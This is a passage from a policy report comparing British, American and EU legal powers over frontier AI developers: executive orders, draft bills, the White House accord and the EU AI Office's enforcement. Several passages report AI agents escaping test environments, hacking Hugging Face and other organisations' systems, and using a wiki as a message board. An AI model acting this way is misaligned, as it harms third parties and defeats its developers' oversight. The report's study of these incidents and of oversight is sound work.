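Two of the other gaps show the limits of testing before release. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the restrictions of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. This happened during testing, so a rule about releases might not have applied. Controls on what companies do internally, the fourth gap, would be more relevant. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a different committee on science, wrote to Narayan about the episode in the House of Commons'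 *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The eighth gap concerns releases such as publishing model weights. Once other people have copied the weights, a recall order cannot retrieve them, so any effective control has to come earlier.

The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about which risks society should accept and which safeguards companies must adopt. Research institutions would inform those decisions. One advantage is that the institute could keep giving companies technical advice while ministers or a regulator took responsibility for unwelcome orders. But companies might stop confiding in the institute once they knew that its findings could lead to an order.

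The committee proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Commons committees can recommend laws, but the government decides whether to introduce most of them.

### Attempts to give Britain binding powers

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. In November, Kyle said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but the bill did not appear.

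By October 2025 ministers were defending the existing arrangement. When an MP asked what effect compulsory pre-release testing would have, Narayan described the institute's voluntary work and its findings. That month a member of the House of Lords also asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd of Effra (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* by stressing its commitment to rigorous scientific research.

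Narayan's answer of April 2026 explains that, because AI has so many applications, the government thinks the vast majority of systems should be regulated "at the point of use", for example where a bank or a hospital applies them. That September, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticised the results of this policy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates British AI regulation, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Point-of-use rules suit harms that depend on the setting, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, but they are poorly suited to a model that can help anyone attack a computer network, because only its developer can change it for all users.

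The government seemed to be reconsidering. On 23 September 2026 Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In mid-October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

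The clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. This could cover most leading developers, since so many businesses use their models. It is less clear that the clause would help with models no customer has yet received, where the institute's access is weakest. The government would hold the powers, and the institute would have a role only if ministers gave it one.

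Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, so Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it, on Monday 26 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had promised in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) to assess the bill's protections. Its November report still listed powers over model access and deployment among the gaps, so the clause had not given Britain a working power over either.

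On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He said on BBC television that a British law could do little to constrain the progress of frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies develop most of it. He added that such a law might lead foreign companies to withhold their models, leaving Britain without the technology it needs to deal with AI risks. The day before, Metreweli had argued that independent evaluation should become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

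Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would allow the government to require tests. The two could be consistent if Reynolds opposed only a general requirement for every frontier model and the clause gives ministers a power to use in selected cases. The fear of losing access would still apply to both, though less to a power that ministers seldom used.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7 per cent. The four-percentage-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the possible effect of stricter regulation, though it too may have several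 causes.

The government prefers an international agreement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Including the United States would reduce the danger that companies favour one government over another, but the agreement would then need the consent of the US, whose officials interrupted British testing in September. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the negotiations end.

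### Whether trust gives better access than compulsion

There is a serious case for leaving access voluntary. A company benefits from cooperating because expert testers may find flaws its own staff missed. If it trusts them, it can show them an unfinished model and explain how the safeguards work. A law has to define in advance what the company must provide, and a company that expects punishment has reason to provide only that and to have its lawyers check every document first.

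The institute's record supports part of this argument, since voluntary access came earlier than compulsory access. Developers gave the institute deep access in 2025 without any legal obligation, and it had tested dozens of models before August 2026, when the European Commission could first fine a company for refusing access to a model. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes that power. Whether voluntary access also goes deeper than compulsory access would is unknown, because Britain has never had a legal power to compel it.

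The committee agrees that voluntary cooperation made the institute's "invaluable work" possible, and wants to protect it. But it says cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The refusal over Mythos 5.1 is a clear example of the access problem.

Parliament could combine the two approaches by creating a legal power that officials used only after a company refused access. Cooperative companies would notice little change, and the others would know that they could not avoid a test by delaying. Such a power might make some companies more guarded even if nobody used it. Parliament would have to weigh that drawback against the present risk that the institute can lose its access at any time.

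A British legal power would not necessarily have ended the White House hold. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and the wishes of their own government, which had imposed a binding restriction on exports only three months earlier. The British government could fine them or threaten to bar them from the British market, but it would then risk losing the models it wanted to examine. Reynolds's objection is strong here, but weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would give officials information without delaying a release.

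Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. The institute could help write testing requirements for the AI that the government and critical infrastructure operators buy, and the national accreditation service could certify British firms to carry out the tests. A buyer needs no statute to refuse a product. The US Atomic Energy Commission had similar leverage over uranium mines in the 1950s because it was their only customer, although its lawyers doubted that it could use that leverage. Britain is one of many customers for AI, so a developer could more easily give up the sale.

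## The US federal institute, its orders and its accords

The United States announced an AI safety institute in the same week as Britain, and the institute still exists under a different name. A count of institutions therefore shows one American institute in every year since 2023. Federal authority over AI developers was much less steady. President Biden created a legal duty to report large training runs, and President Trump abolished it within fifteen months.

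### The duty to report large training runs

Biden created the duty on 30 October 2023 in the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it. It can bind private companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the power to obtain information in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

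Section 4.2 of the order told the commerce secretary to require reports from two groups within 90 days:

- Companies that were developing a very powerful model, or planned to, had to describe the training, their protections against theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests.
- Anyone who owned or was acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

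The order set temporary thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations. The duty applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It applied to a cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological threshold in under 17 minutes.

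No model known in October 2023 had been trained with 10^26 operations, so the duty affected only the few companies planning the next generation. It bound them whether or not they had signed the White House promises that July. The order supplied compulsory information, an item on the checklist for binding authority, and the Act's penalties backed it. It did not let officials inspect a model, withhold permission or stop a release, so a company that reported an alarming test result could legally continue.

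The Commerce Department began using the power in early 2024, and that September it proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty after less than a year.

Its legal basis was also open to challenge. Opponents argued that Congress had not meant a law on defence production to cover the ordinary business of software companies, and no court settled the question before the order ended. Congress could have removed both weaknesses by writing the duty into a statute, as it did with the reporting powers of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

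### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. The companies' compulsory reports went to the same department, but the institute had no regulatory powers and needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

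It obtained that consent in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In October 2024 Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the institute 180 days to attempt voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Because the tests were voluntary, the institute still depended on the companies' cooperation.

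In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing, with instructions to make voluntary agreements and concentrate on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. *Winning the Race* (2025), the federal government's AI policy plan under Trump, also assigned it to evaluate models from foreign rivals, especially China.

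Someone who tracks institutions by name would notice the June renaming but could easily miss the January revocation, which was the only one of the two to remove a legal power. CAISI kept the institute's basic method of testing models by agreement, and by 2026 five leading companies were voluntarily giving the government early access.

CAISI also has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could change its mandate again without asking Congress. ArcaMax reports that a House draft of June 2026 would establish it in law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) says the draft would give CAISI a central role in evaluating models, developing standards, reporting incidents and independently verifying companies' claims. If Congress passed the draft, CAISI would gain a good deal of authority, but the number of American institutes would stay at one.

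### Voluntary reviews and a compulsory restriction

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises as an attempt to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation and protect information systems. Officials used it to create a system for reviewing models before release. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before public release, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The White House went through the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. The threshold that determines which models the scheme covers is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has failed to submit one.

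Ten days after Trump signed this order, the administration imposed its 18-day restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government therefore had some power over a finished model, although it had founded no new body to exercise it. That power applied to foreign customers, so it was much narrower than a general right to keep a dangerous model from Americans too.

Five Democratic senators complained about how the administration used its influence. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls the government's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard" and its standards for national security risk opaque. The senators belonged to the opposition, but their complaint has some force, since a company cannot easily prepare for a test whose standard it does not know. Companies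 that want the government's goodwill may also feel obliged to take part in a legally voluntary scheme. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, which shows how much officials can achieve by asking.

| Date | Event | American AI safety institutes | Federal duty aimed at frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs his order | 0 | Announced, not yet in force |
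| 1 November 2023 | Harris announces the institute | 1 | Announced, not yet in force |
| Early 2024 | Commerce begins to require reports | 1 | Report large training runs and clusters |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | 1 | None |
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the institute | 1 | None |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Officials restrict two Anthropic models | 1 | Limit foreign access |
| Early December 2026 | Six companies agree dates for voluntary controls | 1 | None |

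### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

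The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
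2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The concern about hacking came from recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

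The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that a company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequence.

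The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Five of the six companies had already promised the White House in 2023, among other things, to let outsiders test their models. Amazon and Microsoft had made the same promises but did not sign the accord.

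The government also set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A count of new institutions would rise by two that autumn, for the accord and the task force.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies and the White House announced some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

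| Deadline | What each company promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | When the last controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
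| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the committee actually meets by then |

All five promises, including their deadlines, are voluntary. No official can fine a company for missing a deadline, and no law requires a company to act on its auditor's findings. The last promise is worded more weakly than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as announcing that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, whereas they "committed" to having minimum standards in place.

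The December dates are still an improvement on the promises of 2023, which had no deadlines. By New Year, anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. The announcement of the dates also came quickly, only 65 days after the signing of the accord. Companies can start an audit while Congress argues over a definition, and the results could help legislators write a better law.

But a large company can hire an auditor at little cost, while delaying a profitable model because the auditor found a fault would cost it far more, and the accord sets no deadline for fixing faults. Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties applies here. If all six companies meet the first deadlines, that will be weak evidence that they would keep the expensive part of the promise.

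### Bills with audits and daily penalties

Several politicians wanted to impose legal duties on the companies, while Trump wanted them to police themselves. In September 2026, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would create a safety board and punish violations with daily penalties. In an interview published soon afterwards in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz argued that Congress should make rules now, before something "horrifying" happens.

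Senator Mark Warner had already proposed a Secure AI Development Act in July. Warner's office (2026) announced that the bill would require the most advanced models to go through a secure testing environment before deployment. It would leave the reporting of safety incidents voluntary.

Daily penalties give a company a reason to correct a violation quickly, because the cost rises the longer it waits. The House draft that would put CAISI into law would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its audit rules or seriously misrepresenting the facts, or at most $365 million for a full year of violation. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, about 80 times as much. The fine would be noticeable, but a company that expected large profits from a model might pay it as a business expense. It would be harder for the company to treat a power to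 stop the model that way.

The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but called its auditing rules "aggressive" and feared they could expose trade secrets. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

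A different bill would require developers to give the government a model's weights and the software needed to run it, so that the National Security Agency (NSA) could test the model within 21 days, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The British institute has never had the power to compel such access. But developers could release the model without waiting for the results, and the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements about them.

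### Anthropic's draft and the power to block a model

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It did contain a power to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describe how it would work:

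1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and examine a company and its frontier models from time to time. The company may pay them, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluators find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
3. The government asks a judge in Washington to prohibit the model's release or use.
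4. The judge may do so only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

The judge could not block a model that evaluators expected to help criminals cause $900 million in damage through hacking, without injuring anyone. The judge also could not act if evaluators thought a catastrophe was likely within a few years but could not show that it was imminent. This second limit is more serious, because evaluators often find a dangerous ability long before anyone uses it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government could obtain an injunction by showing that someone was about to break a rule, without proving that a disaster was near.

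Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, this could happen because the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. If Congress made the court procedure the only route, officials could lose faster powers they already have, such as those used for the restriction of June 2026.

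Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft bill's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said congressional offices had asked what its published proposals would look like as a bill. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas, such as slowing the pace of development, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but objects that a safety-minded company offered Congress such a weak starting point for negotiations.

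A court test would require the government to present evidence and let the company answer it before an independent judge. That would address the senators' complaint about haphazard decisions and opaque standards better than a classified threshold does. The main problem is that the draft sets the standard of proof too high. Congress could keep the judge and lower the standard, for example by letting a court suspend a release for a few weeks while evaluators investigate a credible danger.

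Senate negotiators were considering a broader power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft combined this power with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. A few days earlier, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

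By early December 2026, neither the Schatz–Warner bill nor Anthropic's draft had become law. Anthropic had promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

How Congress treats state laws could matter as much as any new federal power. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override some state laws for three years, and the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's would also displace some. California already has binding rules for frontier developers. If Congress replaced such rules with a weaker federal law, American developers could have fewer legal duties than before.

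## The European AI Office

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European AI Office both tests advanced AI models and enforces a law, the EU AI Act, on the companies that make them. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The Act formally gives most of the powers to the Commission, which acts through the Office.

### Founding, duties and powers

The European Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August that year, according to the Commission's FAQ. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models had to follow the Act's rules from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and punish them only from 2 August 2026. Both dates appear in a Commission text reprinted by the news site EUbusiness.

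Some press accounts confuse these dates. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the Act itself would come into force in August 2026. The Chinese newspaper report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) dates the founding of the Office to 2 August 2025, when the Act's chapter on governance began to apply, but the Office had existed for a year and a half by then. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement started on 2 August 2026.

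Counting institutions therefore credits the EU with a new body in January 2024, but its binding authority over model providers began 921 days later. During the last year of that period, companies had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them for ignoring them. The Commission planned to spend that year helping companies comply. It also planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But the 60-member panel first met only shortly before the year ended, so it can have done little to fill the enforcement gap.

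### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's order. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

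These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The four powers

| Article | Power | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission states its legal basis and purpose, lists what it needs and sets a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | The Office consults the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. It must also have found the company's documents insufficient, or be investigating a systemic risk |
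| 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate. For an order to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must also have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission finds an intentional or negligent breach, sends the company its preliminary findings and hears its reply |

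The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it uses any of the first three powers. If, during talks about an Article 93 measure, the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German report on the powers, KIberblick expects such talks to come before most orders.

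Article 92, which gives the power of access, applied from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for using that power, which began on 10 August. Besides sending prompts to a model, the Commission can ask for its source code, its weights and the computers that run it, and can inspect and change the state of the system while testing. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

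The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months, and the company can object to the choice if it gives reasons. These rules could matter because people who know how to test frontier models have often worked with the companies that build them.

The same rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that a company broke the Act. The Commission doesn't need a judge's permission, but the company can challenge the decision in EU courts afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill for the United States would require officials to convince a judge first.

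Fines take longer because the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and reaches €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and KIberblick point out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, as well as for breaching its duties.

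The Office thus has five of the six items on the checklist for binding authority, with some limits. It cannot require prior permission. A provider must notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk but may then release it without approval. An order to withdraw a model covers only the EU market. The Office's access is also narrower than that of Euratom's nuclear inspectors, who could enter a plant. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the AI Act does not directly empower the Commission to conduct interviews or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale. McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff. It would probably need their agreement unless it were acting as a market surveillance authority.

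### The information requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Later dates in the press refer to announcements. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, placed the first use of the powers in the same week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports a public statement of 1 September.

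More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports. That number can give the wrong impression of a broad safety inquiry. In Euractiv's account, it refers to companies that had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, many of which had published little or nothing about their training data. Only some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety:

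- How do they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model?
- How much access do they give to outside evaluators, and what do they do with the advice they receive?
- How do they monitor the use of a model after its release?

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. The Star describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

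It is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. In September the Commission would not say, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier indicated that most requests had gone to companies with which the Office had no informal contact. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both companies had received requests about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had first found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed the same day that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

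Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

This sequence is the best evidence so far that the law gives officials a useful power. When the companies' voluntary documents proved inadequate, the Office could make a demand backed by fines, whereas the British institute could only have asked again. But the Commission has not published the answers, and by late November it had announced no compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine. That month three campaign groups urged EU leaders to make sure it uses these stronger measures. They added that the heaviest duties depend on what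 companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the means to check claims about things like computing power and test results.

### Reporting of the summer's incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shortly before the new powers began. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

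The Commission disputed this. On 31 July an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed it privately of their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that is right, Benifei was wrong about the Commission, although members of parliament may well have learned from the blog post. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, observed that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible for it, a criticism the Commission's reply does not answer.

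A different incident supports Benifei better. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service programmers use to share software. Researchers published the details on 11 September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act requires. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier declined to say when that report had arrived.

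Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He added that lawyers have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

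The Commission replied that a provider's duties apply over a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, its case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties towards the Office for it. The other model was more capable and unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to get out.

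The answer matters beyond this case because a developer may discover a model's most dangerous abilities months before releasing it. Under a narrow reading, the Office would have to wait for the release. Even on the Commission's reading, taking a model off the market is a poor response to a laboratory accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead restrict the model's internet access until the company had fixed the problem.

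### The Office's staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Official figures are close. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a Commission official gave a total of 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told a member of parliament in a reply that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

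McNeil describes 38 additional people as a new team that would start monitoring companies in August. The official's account suggests these jobs did not yet exist. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The safety team therefore has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. A team that size can feasibly read the answers, but examining the weights and source code of several frontier models at once would be much harder. Pour Demain, a policy group that campaigns for strict enforcement, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That is more than twice the size of the current safety and compliance teams combined.

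The Office can supplement its staff by appointing outside experts to evaluate models, and it has invited bids from contractors to help assess AI agents. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing. The European Commission says the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The Office has also used the Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, so its methods were still being developed.

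Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, because the most serious risks come from those developers and a small team could get to know their systems well. The August requests did the opposite in one respect, since most of them concerned copyright, where the Office could easily check compliance by looking for a published form.

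### Pressure and delay

The Office's most important targets are American companies, whose government objects to European regulation. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Campaigners feared that such threats would make the Commission timid. They urged it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and Touzet predicted that the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years.

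Some of the industry's resistance is quieter. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but where they have not signed, the Office has more work because it must judge compliance without a shared checklist.

The Commission has publicly answered its critics by saying that the law is sufficient. Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In September Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their house in order, and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Benifei agreed that the powers exist, but told Soares that the Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. These positions are compatible, because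 a law can give the right powers to an agency that is too small or too cautious to use them.

In September 2025 Virkkunen opposed postponing the AI Act, as MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports. But two months later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps select job applicants. Those rules had been due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point.

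Lawfare notes that the postponement did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule. Still, the postponement shows that recording a future in-force date as certain is risky, because the legislature that set the date can change it.

### Access compared with Britain

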